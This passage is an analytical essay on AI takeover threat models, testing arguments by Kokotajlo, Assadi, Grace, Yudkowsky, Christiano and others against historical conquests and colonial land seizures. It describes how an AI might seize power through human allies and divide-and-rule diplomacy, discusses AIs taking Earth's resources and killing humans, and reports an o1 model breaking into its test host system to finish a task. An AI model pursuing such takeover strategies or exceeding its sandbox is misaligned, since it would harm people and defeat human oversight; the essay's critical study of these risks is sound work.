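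He therefore added a second advantage, strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he attributed to experience. The Spanish had already conquered Caribbean islands and the Canaries, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts along the African coast. Moctezuma and Atahualpa had never dealt with strangers who would kidnap their host.

If this is right, an AI might be able to take over with better software for drones, hacking and propaganda, and an edge in judgment like Cortés's. It would not need swarms of tiny robots. Kokotajlo thought this could happen even in a slow takeoff, while people still controlled many weaker AIs.

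A commenter replied by quoting the military historian Bret Devereaux, who thinks Native American armies were thousands of years behind those of the Old World's farming societies in military technology, though often not in other technology. In his view, horses, steel and disciplined formations would each have been enough, and a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the Atlantic. He also thinks Portuguese warships were practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean at the time, which makes Albuquerque a weaker example of a narrow lead.

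Devereaux's point weakens the claim that a modest lead is enough, at least when the lead is in weaponry. But a superintelligence would have a lead in intelligence, which the Spanish lacked, and could use it to develop better weapons too.

### Disease

The forecaster Matthew Barnett objected that Kokotajlo had barely mentioned disease, which Barnett considered the main cause of the conquests. Europeans brought smallpox, measles and other diseases to which Native Americans had no immunity. Barnett cited estimates that smallpox killed 60 to 90 percent of the Inca population within a few years. He also pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, because Africans were already used to Old World diseases. He thought the lesson for AI was to worry about engineered pandemics.

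Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that even a terrible epidemic left the Spanish vastly outnumbered. He argued that if a small force could beat an opponent 10,000 times its size after disease had removed nine-tenths of the opponent's strength, it could still beat a healthy opponent 1,000 times its size. Another commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo took a 90 percent fall in population to mean a 90 percent fall in power, whereas Barnett thought that a society that had lost that many people, including its commanders, would hardly function.

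The order of events in Mexico partly supports Kokotajlo. Cortés had captured Moctezuma, and Moctezuma had died, before smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520. The disease also killed many of Cortés's allies. But the Aztecs had expelled Cortés before smallpox reached the city, and he won the war only after it had spread there and killed Moctezuma's successor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

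Kokotajlo first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the concession after reading three history books. He also read Charles Mann's *1493*, which gives disease a much larger role, and thought it exaggerated. He seems right that disease was not needed to capture an emperor. But his original caveat was sensible for Peru, because he has no example of Pizarro's methods working against a healthy and united empire.

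### Allies

Historians have also questioned whether the force was small. According to the Publishers Weekly review of historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Indigenous allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and the conquest was in many respects a civil war among Indigenous peoples. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up about one in 80 soldiers at the final siege of Tenochtitlan, and perhaps only one in 200.

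Kokotajlo made these allies central to his June 2020 talk. He described takeover as a diplomatic process in which a newcomer persuades people to obey. The newcomer wins a small victory, gains followers, and uses them to win a larger one. People join because they expect others to join, and beaten rivals can become allies. An AI might start by advising one group of humans in its quarrel with another and end up in charge of both.

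That is a reasonable account of Mexico, and it gives humans a larger part in their own defeat than most stories of AI takeover do. It also means that an AI would need human allies for a while and would have to offer them something. Some of the Spaniards' allies, including Tlaxcala, later benefited from their alliance.

Kokotajlo's remarks on division among the conquerors are more relevant to trade optimism. Cortés fought other Spaniards in the middle of his campaign, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war over Peru, but this infighting did not save the Aztecs or the Incas. Hanson hoped that the robots' need for law among themselves would protect humans too. The conquistadors shared a king and a legal system, and they sued one another over the spoils for decades. Their law determined which Spaniard got the labour of a conquered town, but at first it did little to stop Spaniards from taking that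 labour.

### What happened to the conquered

Guive Assadi, who wrote *The case for AI property rights*, thinks people who cite these conquests exaggerate how much the winners took. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he said that total expropriation and genocide are quite rare even when a much more advanced society conquers a weaker one. His examples include the Aztec royal family, who became Spanish nobility, and the princes of Hyderabad, who kept their position throughout British rule in India.

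He also told a story about the Mongols, who considered killing the people of conquered China and turning the country into pasture. An adviser named Yelü Chucai persuaded them that it would be more profitable to let the Chinese keep farming and tax them. The story comes from Chinese biographies of Yelü Chucai and concerns only northern China, but it illustrates well Assadi's point that conquerors who can live off other people's work have a reason to let them live and keep their tools.

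By Assadi's standard, though, a conqueror who took nine-tenths of a people's land would not have carried out "total" expropriation. When the host, Daniel Filan, pressed him on this, Assadi agreed that partial expropriation is common and can be economically rational. He thinks it would be more likely to happen to humans if AIs had no property of their own. Judging whether humans would be safe therefore requires knowing how much people usually lost, and which people lost it.

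### Nobles and commoners in New Spain

Assadi is right about Moctezuma's family. Cortés granted Moctezuma's daughter Isabel the town of Tacuba and its tribute, and another branch of the family became Spanish counts in 1627. Familiar nobles were useful to the Spanish because they could help run the country. But Moctezuma had died a captive, and in 1525 Cortés hanged Cuauhtémoc, the last Aztec emperor.

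Tlaxcala did better than almost any other Indigenous state. *La República de Los Indios* (Ocon, 2024) describes how its council first heard of the Spanish in August 1519. The council decided to offer friendship in public but attack anyway, and planned to blame other people if the attack failed. The attack failed, and the Tlaxcalans became Cortés's most important allies against the Aztecs, who had recently besieged them.

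In 1535 the Spanish king promised Tlaxcala autonomy. Its new Spanish-style town council was largely the old council under another name, and the special relationship lasted until Spanish rule in Mexico collapsed nearly three centuries later. Ocon attributes this to constant negotiation by Tlaxcalan leaders, who adopted Catholicism, appealed to one colonial authority after another, and presented themselves as loyal vassals with privileges that the crown had to respect. *The Persistence of Nahua Culture*, from Chicago's Newberry Library, describes a collection there that includes copies of those privileges from 1732 to 1808.

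Even so, the promises were never secure, and an early alliance with the Spanish did not guarantee good treatment. Tlaxcala petitioned for almost two centuries to be free of tribute. Ocon calls the province a unique exception and notes that the Spanish crushed other native allies, even though those allies faced the same gap in power and also helped to win the war.

Spanish law gave some Indigenous people enforceable rights. *Indian Lords, Hispanic Gentlemen* (Villella, 2012) describes how don José Mariano Sánchez de Salazar Zitlalpopoca applied in 1773 to run a gold embroidery shop in Mexico City, a trade open only to people of good lineage. He proved his descent from a Tlaxcalan leader of 1519 and produced royal decrees that gave Indigenous lords the same legal status as minor Spanish nobles. He got his license on condition that he never take a non-Spanish apprentice. His family was unusual,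 since most of the Indigenous nobility had declined by then.

Commoners fared far worse. The crown gave Spaniards grants called encomiendas, which entitled them to the labour and tribute of Indigenous communities. In Peru from the 1570s, the government drafted more than 13,000 men a year to work in and around the silver mines of Potosí. Estimates of central Mexico's population in 1519 run from about 5 million to 25 million, and by the early 1600s only 1 or 2 million Indigenous people were left. Epidemics caused most of the deaths. Nobody had planned the epidemics, but forced labour and hunger made them deadlier.

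Many villages in New Spain kept farmland throughout this collapse, partly because the Spanish needed them to grow food and pay tribute. Villages could also defend their land in court, and from the 1590s Mexico City had a special court for Indigenous people's cases. If AIs treated humanity as Spain treated central Mexico, most people would die, though some survivors would keep legal ownership of their land.

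### The Indian princes

When British rule in India ended in 1947, more than 500 princes still governed about two-fifths of the land and roughly a quarter of the people. This supports Assadi's argument much better than Mexico does, though the British took some time to settle on leaving the princes alone.

Under the usual treaty, a prince paid for British-commanded troops and gave up an independent foreign policy. Princes who fell behind on the payments often had to hand over territory. Hyderabad, Assadi's example, gave up control of the rich cotton district of Berar in 1853 because of such debts. Around the same time the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, was annexing states whose rulers died without a natural heir, and in 1856 he annexed Awadh on the ground that its king governed badly.

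Anger over the annexations helped cause the great rebellion of 1857. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights and seek no more territory. Several large states had stayed loyal during the rebellion, and Dalhousie's successor as governor-general compared them to breakwaters in a storm.

This sequence fits Assadi's theory. Taking some rulers' states alarmed other people with something to lose, the backlash did the British great harm, and they stopped taking states. It also counts against the idea that treatment simply gets worse as the gap in power grows. The princes of 1900 were safer than the rulers of the strongest Indian states had been a century earlier, though none of them could have fought the British as well.

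India's princes were safe because they were useful to the British, collecting taxes and keeping order at their own expense. Their subjects were in a quite different position, as were Indians under direct British rule. After the East India Company took over tax collection in Bengal in 1765, a famine killed millions of people there, yet in 1771 the Company collected more revenue than it had before the famine. It did not need to confiscate Bengal's farms because it could tax whatever the farmers grew.

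### Tasmania

Assadi accepts that total expropriation may have benefited the conquerors in one case, the British colonization of Tasmania. Most estimates of the island's Aboriginal population when the British arrived in 1803 range from about 3,000 to 8,000, though a few are much lower or higher.

For the first two decades there were few colonists. But between 1817 and 1824 the colonial population rose from about 2,000 to more than 12,000, and settlers with sheep took over the open grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted. The fighting that followed, known as the Black War, was at its worst from about 1824 to 1831. The historian Nicholas Clements estimates that it killed more than 200 colonists and between 600 and 900 Aboriginal people. The writer Keith Windschuttle argued in 2002 that far fewer Aboriginal people were killed, but most specialists reject his count.

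Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur declared martial law in 1828. In 1830 he sent about 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts across the island in a line to drive Aboriginal people out of the settled districts, and they caught two. Over the next few years George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, persuaded most of the survivors to leave with him, increasingly backed by the threat of force. The government put about 200 of them on Flinders Island (Assadi misnamed it Baffin Island in the interview), where most died, largely of chest infections. In 1847 it moved the remaining 47 to a former convict station near Hobart.

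Assadi expects AI to be different from the Tasmanian case because the capability gap there was enormous and the two sides did not start out under one system of property. He also makes three claims about the Tasmanians themselves, and specialists or Tasmanian Aboriginal people dispute each of them at least in part.

The gap in technology was very large, but Assadi overstates it when he says that the Tasmanians had lost so much technology in their long isolation that they were "like a human group from half a million years ago". There were no modern humans then. Archaeologists do find that bone tools and fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites a few thousand years ago, and Rhys Jones argued in the 1970s that a small, isolated population had gradually forgotten useful skills. Others replied that people may have given up fishing because seals and shellfish were better food. The claim that the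 Tasmanians could not make fire rests on thin and conflicting colonial reports, and the botanist Beth Gott argued in 2002 that they could. They also travelled in bark canoes to islands several kilometers offshore.

He also says that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. They had no central government, but they had leaders the British could have negotiated with, and eventually did. On the last day of 1831, Robinson met a group that included the war leaders Tongerlongter and Montpelliatta and persuaded them to stop fighting. A week later they walked into Hobart and met Arthur at Government House. In 1846, Aboriginal people on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had not been captured but had given up their country under an agreement with Arthur, and that they had kept their side of it. The historian Henry Reynolds takes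 this claim seriously. The British broke the promises they had made. Arthur himself came to think that failing to make a treaty at the outset had been a "fatal error".

Assadi's third claim is that the Tasmanians are "basically extinct", though he mentions one small population descended from Aboriginal women and seal hunters. Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born on Flinders Island, lived until 1905, outliving Truganini, who died in 1876 and used to be called the last Tasmanian. Smith recorded songs in her own language and has many descendants. The women who lived with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait, many of whom the sealers had abducted, also have many descendants. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Some have roots on the mainland, and community organizations disagree about who belongs. The Tasmanian Aboriginal community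 has won back land, including the Flinders Island settlement and most of Cape Barren Island, and has rebuilt a language from old word lists and recordings.

Tasmania is no less alarming after these corrections. If its people were more capable than Assadi says and had leaders who could make a deal, then an enormous gap in capability and a lack of anyone to negotiate with can't fully explain what the British did to them.

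### Land, labour and law

The size of the power gap explains these outcomes poorly. It determined whether the stronger side could do as it liked, but Tlaxcala fared better than other allies that were no weaker, and the Indian princes became safer as the gap widened.

The conquerors' aims are a better guide to how they treated the people they conquered. The Spanish in Mexico and the British in India lived largely off taxes and other people's labour, so they exploited huge populations and left many of them on their land. Tasmania's settlers wanted grass for sheep and had convicts to do the work. Sealers there had the same advantage in weapons over the same people, but they wanted women who could hunt seals and catch seabirds. They often treated these women brutally, yet families survived on the sealers' islands while Aboriginal society in the sheep country was being destroyed.

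There are too few cases to prove a rule, and disease makes all of them harder to interpret. Still, the pattern is a bad sign for humans if AIs have no use for their labour, because land and energy would then be the main things humans had that AIs might want.

Assadi answers that humans and AIs would share one system of property from the start, unlike the British and the Tasmanians. The difference is real, but the colonial government in Tasmania regarded Aboriginal people as British subjects, and its courts hanged four Aboriginal men in 1825 and 1826. The same courts did not recognize Aboriginal ownership of the land, would not hear Aboriginal people's sworn evidence, and almost never punished a settler for killing them. In New Spain, by contrast, Indigenous villages could own land and sue, and these rights sometimes protected them. It probably helped that the crown wanted their tribute and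 did not want local Spaniards to become too powerful.

None of these peoples had lived securely under a shared law for generations before losing their usefulness, which is the situation Assadi expects humans to be in. The Indian princes after independence come closest. The Indian army took over Hyderabad in 1948, but its ruler kept a vast private fortune. India's constitution of 1950 guaranteed the princes annual payments in return for giving up their states. By then they had no armies, and the government could run the country without them. In 1971 parliament amended the constitution and stopped the payments. Opponents warned that breaking the promise endangered other rights, but Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had just won a large majority and went ahead. The princes kept their lives and many of their palaces. As Indian citizens, they could also vote and stand for parliament, and several did.

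## 2023 to 2025: ants, sunlight and small amounts of kindness

Since 2023 several writers have argued that animals are a poor guide to how AIs would treat people, because animals, unlike conquered peoples, can't talk to the stronger side. When someone suggests that AIs might trade with humans, a common reply is "We don't trade with ants", meaning that the stronger side has no reason to pay for what it can take. In an essay with that title, Katja Grace (2023), a co-founder of AI Impacts, argued that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate, not because ants are weak.

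### What ants could sell

Grace lists many jobs ants could do for people, including cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carrying glue into cracks, digging tunnels, checking inside walls for smoke, and spying. Farmers have used ants against crop pests since about 400 AD. Ants could also help simply by leaving a kitchen before someone poisons them.

She then estimates a price. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food, which costs about $3 if they accept sugar. Grace raises the offer to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. She bases her estimate of their work on meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony clears a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so ants could keep the floor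 clean for about $5 a day, compared with around $35 an hour for light cleaning by a person.

Her price is probably too high. At 2 milligrams of food per ant, 70 grams would feed only 35,000 ants, so if the colony eats roughly what it carries off, it might do the job for less than 20 cents. Sweeping is also one of the jobs where people compete best with ants.

Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. People can't tell ants what they want done or make them understand that they would be paid for it. Ants may also lack the memory and stable identity to keep a promise for five minutes. Even a crude message would help, since many households would happily put out a plate of honey if that got every ant to leave. AIs and humans can already talk, so they won't have this problem. Grace doubts that they would need to share all their concepts, because "go over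 there and we won't kill you" would be very useful by itself.

That message is a threat as well as an offer. Grace writes that people can't take most of the ants' services by force, but that is partly because ants don't understand orders. Anyone who could offer ants sugar to clean a pipe could also threaten to destroy their nest if they refused. Robinson gave the surviving Tasmanians a message much like Grace's, and most of those who went with him died on Flinders Island. When two sides can talk, the weaker one can make a deal, but the stronger one can also demand surrender or forced labor.

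Grace concedes that ants also have an advantage over people, because ants can do many things that humans can't, whereas AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point. Humans would then be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to humans. But she adds that AIs might become very powerful well before that, leaving people with niche jobs for a while. Her essay is a good reason to stop using ants as the example, but it gives people little reason to expect pay once machines can do their work for less than it costs a human to survive.

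### Animals that understand payment

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that people already communicate with many animals, some of which understand exchange, and still don't trade with them. Branwen's example was Lassie, who gets a biscuit however many millions the trainer earns. If dogs are disobedient, people breed more obedient ones, which is how they turned wolves into dogs. Branwen also doubted that a chimpanzee could do any work worth $20,000 a year, and pointed out that its keeper has to worry about a sudden attack.

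He also suggested that people drove the Syrian wild ass extinct after finding that horses were better to ride. The dates don't fit this well. Horses spread through the Middle East about 4,000 years ago, but the last known Syrian wild asses died in 1927, after hunters had acquired rifles and cars. The species therefore survived for thousands of years after it stopped being useful to people.

One dog owner replied to Branwen that better communication would lead to more trade. The owner would gladly give a dog many treats to stop eating deer droppings, but has no way to explain the deal.

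People do have something like a trading relationship with one wild animal. In parts of Africa, a bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to bees' nests, and the people take the honey and leave it the wax. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found in 2016 that honey hunters in northern Mozambique roughly doubled their chance of getting a guide by making a special call. Nobody owns or breeds these birds, and they can refuse to help. Grace would predict this relationship, but the custom has faded in places where people can buy sugar or keep their own bees.

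Communication therefore seems necessary for trade but not sufficient. People trade with honeyguides because they can't easily own the birds' knowledge of the forest, whereas they can own a dog and control its breeding. Slavery is stronger evidence than either example, since slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved and still chose to own them.

AIs might also replace humans instead of bargaining with them, as Sotala and Yampolskiy had warned. Soares added the example of cows in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which he wrote partly in reply to Grace. He argued that people keep cows because they don't yet know how to turn the same matter into something more useful, and that cattle numbers might collapse once companies can grow meat without cows.

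### Pigs, sloths and the ice-cream seller

In his conversation with Daniel Filan on AXRP, Assadi used Grace's ants to argue that humans' treatment of animals is little evidence of how AIs would treat humans. He said he would even trade with mosquitoes, giving them fake blood if they agreed to stop biting. Filan was less sure that the comparison failed, because ants can't grasp the idea of trade and humans might be equally unable to grasp whatever AIs use to cooperate.

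Filan's clearest example was an AI that could run an accurate simulation of a possible partner. Assadi said that before starting a business with someone, he would like to watch a simulation of them in a thousand situations to see whether they would defraud him. Neither could name other such abilities, but Filan thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every important method of cooperation.

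Assadi answered with an example from his essay, a beach ice-cream seller who could study Amazon's corporate structure and software for ten years without understanding them, yet keeps his property. Assadi argued that people take part in an economy at whatever level they understand, as long as both sides started out in the same system of property.

This is a good reply to the idea that AIs would have to exclude humans because humans couldn't follow their most advanced dealings. Owning a house or collecting a dividend takes very little understanding. But Amazon doesn't decide whether the seller has rights. Courts and police can overrule Amazon, and they answer to voters who have much more in common with the seller than with a corporation. Assadi's example assumes a legal order that can restrain AIs and still treats humans as owners, which is what his critics doubt. If AIs could trust one another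 by running simulations, they might need courts less for their own business, and so have less reason to keep courts that protect people.

Filan then pointed out that animals seem to understand at least one basic right, not being killed, but people don't grant it to them. Assadi said that animals don't reciprocate. Wild hogs, cattle and horses sometimes kill people, and he thought chickens would too if they were the size of dinosaurs.

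Filan replied that Assadi's argument doesn't depend on that sort of reciprocity. Assadi expects AIs to respect human property because each AI fears that if it seized that property, a stronger AI might later seize its own. By that reasoning, people should spare pigs for fear of setting an example for AIs, but they don't.

Assadi gave two reasons why AIs might not treat humans the way people treat pigs. People want pigs in particular because they are unusually good food, while most of what an AI could take from humans isn't in their bodies. Most people have also never considered that AIs might one day treat them the way people treat pigs, whereas AIs will know that more advanced AIs are coming. He also wondered whether he should become vegetarian again.

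Filan offered a rough test of this last point. People who work on AI risk have considered stronger successors more than almost anyone. He thought that they are more often vegetarian than the general public, but that most of them still eat meat. The test is weak because a single person's diet will hardly affect how AIs behave. But a single AI might reason the same way about its own small part in robbing humans.

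The two also discussed sloths. A note in the transcript lists four of six sloth species as doing fine, one as vulnerable and one as critically endangered. Assadi blamed deforestation and said that sloths can't understand land ownership or negotiate a reservation. If so, a lack of reciprocity can't be the main reason animals fare badly, because sloths hardly threaten anyone and still lose their forests. Assadi's point about land ownership explains that loss better, and it favors humans, who can own land and argue for it in court. Reciprocity would still matter if people attacked AIs. Assadi said he was not at all optimistic about what would happen to humans who waged a campaign of terrorism against AIs.

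### Seventy-seven dollars

Some optimists think AIs would spare people even without trade or property, because there are so many other resources to use. Yudkowsky answered them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a set of collectors that captures all of its light. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of that light, so the AI would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and the same share of that is $77.18. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not send a stranger $77.18 just because he can afford it.

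Yudkowsky thinks trade would not help much either. Humans who hoped to pay for their sunlight would be like someone trying to sell Arnault a cookie for $77. Arnault might want the cookie, but he can buy one for less elsewhere.

Some readers objected that Arnault does give money away, and one put his donations at around $100 million. Yudkowsky had already said that his point was narrower. Arnault spends money on things he cares about. If he handed out $77 at random, he would run out before making three billion gifts, and there are far more than three billion things he could spend it on. He can easily afford a $77 gift, but his wealth doesn't give him a reason to make one. This is enough to refute the argument that an AI would spare the Earth because the solar system is so large, since an AI that doesn't care about people can use the Earth's share of sunlight as well as the rest.

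A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a better objection, that humans would be asking to keep something they already have. A billionaire who ignores begging letters will usually not steal $77 from the people who wrote them. But billionaires have moral feelings about theft and could be arrested for it. An AI that cared only about how much energy it ended up with would see no difference between taking energy from humans and not giving it to them. The objection therefore holds only if something makes the AI respect existing ownership.

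The argument also assumes that at least one powerful AI would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects this because companies keep replacing easygoing AIs with ones that try harder. He cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server that had failed to start. The model found a way into the system running the test, started the server itself and got the target file. This is good evidence that an AI can persist at an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that one would want unlimited energy for itself. Still, a single AI that wasn't content with a little sunlight would endanger the Earth unless other AIs stopped it.

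Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did care about people could keep them alive with very little power. At 100 watts each, 8 billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts, and the Earth receives roughly 200,000 times that much power from the Sun. He thinks human survival depends on what the AI wants, and that the size of the solar system hardly matters.

He and Soares took up the same question in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In its online supplement, they argue that AIs are unlikely to care about people "even a small amount". That claim matters because 800 gigawatts would be a small request of an AI that did care slightly.

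### A trillionth of the world's income

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made the best-known case for slight kindness in a comment on Soares's 2023 post. Soares had argued that an AI indifferent to humans would kill them by taking their sunlight or burning the living world for fuel. He also argued that it would have a reason to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Christiano guessed that the AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing them.

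Most of this loss comes from delay. An AI that kept the Earth livable would have to build its industry more slowly, which Christiano guessed would set it back by about a month. Galaxies move out of reach over billions of years as the universe expands, so even a year's delay would lose the AI about a billionth of them.

A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that humanity would willingly spend far more than that on goals such as protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that the people paying don't believe in. If AIs had even a faint wish for people to survive, that wish could outweigh everything the AIs would gain by letting people die.

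He did not find this very reassuring. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 percent. AIs fighting one another might seize resources in a hurry, and a fairly weak AI might kill many people, or threaten to, in order to win. A slight dislike of humans would also be enough to change the outcome.

Shulman agreed with almost all of this and also responded to Soares's worry about rival superintelligences. He argued that an AI civilization could assign several superintelligent police to each human, and that running them would take few resources compared with keeping the human alive.

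Christiano expected AIs to have some kindness mainly because humans do. People care a little about weaker creatures even though no one designed them to be kind, whereas developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for being helpful. He thought it odd to be confident that AIs would have a million times less kindness than people. But humans are only one species, which also limited Vinge's use of human conduct as a sample.

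Soares replied that his post was about AIs that don't care at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's supplement, he and Yudkowsky write that an AI that wanted to preserve humans might still change them, just as conservationists might rid nature of mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony if they could.

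Yudkowsky and Soares list other ways that slight concern could go wrong, as illustrations rather than predictions. An AI might grant every human wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. Or it might decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

Christiano answered that ordinary people who try to help a creature, and find that it hates the help, will usually try something else. Grace's point about communication supports this. Unlike a nematode, humans could tell an AI that they didn't want to be edited, and even a slightly kind AI might listen. Soares said the discussion had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and warp them. He still doubted that it would respect their wishes in the way they wanted.

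Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that preserving the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of AIs' long-run resources. Keeping people alive in shelters would take less, and keeping only digital copies of their minds might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared very little about humans might therefore boil the oceans and keep the survivors in shelters.

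Overall, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. John Clark Levin, in a later reply, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because humans would fight back rather than wait while AIs industrialized the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares still think it overwhelmingly likely that everyone would die. None of these estimates is based on a body of comparable cases, so they are best read as what each person finds plausible.

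The disagreement comes partly from two meanings of "caring slightly". An AI might set aside a billionth of whatever it has for humans, so they would get more as its resources grew. Or it might value their survival as much as a fixed number of stars, say 1,000. If it had to choose between sparing the Earth and gaining a galaxy of 100 billion stars, it would take the galaxy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about an AI with mild concern covers this second kind of AI, which becomes more dangerous as more resources become available to it.

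Greenblatt believes kindness usually works more like a share of one's wealth. He says even people who try hard to maximize total good probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. That seems true of people, but their reluctance may come more from a rule against murder than from slight concern for others. If so, an AI would have to acquire a similar rule to show the same reluctance.

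### What slight concern has bought for wildlife

Nature reserves are the nearest thing to a test of what a stronger species will set aside for weaker ones. Protected areas cover roughly 18 percent of the world's land and a smaller share of the ocean. The Paulson Institute and its partners estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on conservation in 2019. That was about 0.15 percent of world income, more than a billion times the one-trillionth share in Christiano's argument.

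That has not reversed the long decline in wild mammals, because leaving wildlife alone would also cost people far more than a trillionth of their income. The reserves suggest that people who care slightly about something will protect it only if doing so costs them little. This doesn't refute Christiano, but it means his argument depends heavily on his estimate of the cost.

The location of reserves fits this pattern, since people have mostly protected places that few others wanted. In a 2009 study of 147 countries, Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found that protected land tends to be higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities than other land.

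A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined a future AI using this against humans who begged it to spare the Earth. The AI would tell them that they had set aside only "occasional low-value fragments" for other species, and mostly for their own pleasure. Someone else replied that the Earth is probably no larger a share of the solar system's planets than national parks are of the Earth's land. This is right by mass, since the Earth makes up only about 0.2 percent of the planets' total mass.

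Mass is a poor guide to what an AI would give up by sparing the Earth, though. At first, the Earth would hold all of the AI's factories, power stations and computers, making it the most valuable place in the solar system. It would become much less valuable only after the AI had built industry elsewhere. Christiano's tiny percentages compare the Earth with everything an AI might eventually own, but an AI racing a rival would care much more about what it needed that year.

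Reserves also show how people who preserve a place can change what lives in it. Staff at Yellowstone National Park killed at least 136 wolves between 1914 and 1926, partly to protect elk and other animals that visitors liked. In 1995 and 1996 the government brought in 31 wolves from Canada, partly because the park by then had too many elk. Both generations of managers wanted to preserve the park, but they couldn't consult the animals and disagreed about which ones belonged there.

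Being able to speak doesn't always help. When Uganda created national parks to protect mountain gorillas in 1991, it evicted the Batwa, who had long lived in those forests by hunting and gathering, even though they could say they wanted to stay. Many have been landless since. An AI that cared a little about life on Earth in general might also decide that other species would do better if it moved humans out.

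## 2024 to 2026: the dispute over Native American land, and the legal record behind it

The United States spent almost a century signing treaties with Native Americans, paying for their land and arguing about it in court. Its history is therefore a better test of whether the law protects a weaker group than the conquest of Mexico or the settlement of Tasmania. It is also relevant to Yudkowsky's remark in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

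Another critic of the trade argument later wrote that colonists hadn't traded much with Native Americans. A reader called this wildly mistaken, citing the fur and deerskin trades, the Native shell beads that were once legal currency in Massachusetts, and the large areas of land that colonists bought. The critic replied that there was still very little trade compared with the amount of theft.

They could both be right, because a people can trade with its neighbours for 150 years and then lose its land in ten. Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens to trade once the stronger side wants the land.

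### Furs and land

European hat makers wanted beaver fur, and from the early 1600s French, Dutch and English traders bought it from Native hunters. These hunters knew the country and worked for far less than anyone brought from Europe. The Hudson's Bay Company, chartered in London in 1670, traded this way from its posts for two centuries. Further south, Carolina merchants shipped an average of about 54,000 deerskins a year to England between 1699 and 1715.

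For long periods this went much as trade optimists would predict. The Company could get furs only if Native people stayed on the land and kept hunting, so it had little reason to bring in farmers. But Canada wanted farmers and a railway to carry them. In 1869 the Company agreed to sell Canada its claim to a vast area around Hudson Bay for £300,000. At treaty talks in 1874, a Saulteaux chief named Pasqua pointed at a Company man and said that his people wanted that money, but they didn't get it.

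Trade could also lead directly to the loss of land. Hunters in the Southeast bought guns and cloth on credit and fell behind on payments as deer became scarce. In 1773 the Creeks and Cherokees gave up about two million acres in Georgia to clear their debts to traders.

Yudkowsky is clearly right that land was worth more to Americans than furs, at least by the 1830s. In 1836 the federal government sold about $25 million of public land, while the country exported less than $1 million of furs and skins. The comparison is rough, because 1836 was the peak of a land boom and Americans also bought furs themselves, but the gap is too wide for either to change the conclusion.

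That explains why settlers wanted the land, but not why they took it by force. Land can also be bought, and for decades the United States usually offered to buy it.

### Fighting or negotiating

In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney asked why Native Americans and settlers increasingly went to war if both sides would have preferred a settlement. According to Shawn Regan's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, in The American Conservative, they answered that people fight when they would lose less that way than by negotiating. Better weapons make fighting easier, while clear land rights make negotiation easier because a buyer knows whom to pay.

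As a made-up example, suppose settlers would gain $100,000 from a piece of land. They think they have an 80 percent chance of winning a war that would cost them $50,000, so fighting is worth $30,000 to them on average. They would therefore pay up to $70,000 to get the land peacefully. The people who live there value it at $80,000 and think they have a 50 percent chance of keeping it in a war that would cost them $10,000. Fighting is also worth $30,000 to them on average, so both sides would do better with a sale at, say, $50,000.

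Now suppose the federal government sends an army. The war costs as much as before, but taxpayers elsewhere pay for most of it and the settlers pay only $5,000. Fighting is now worth $75,000 to the settlers, so they will pay no more than $25,000 for the land. The owners still want at least $30,000, so there is no sale.

The two sides in this example disagree about who would win. If the owners agreed with the settlers about the odds, fighting would be worth only $6,000 to them, and they might sell for anything between $6,000 and $25,000. So a cheap army can lead either to war or to a treaty on much worse terms. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) studied the terms of treaties and concluded that the government did use its military strength to lower the prices it paid for Native land.

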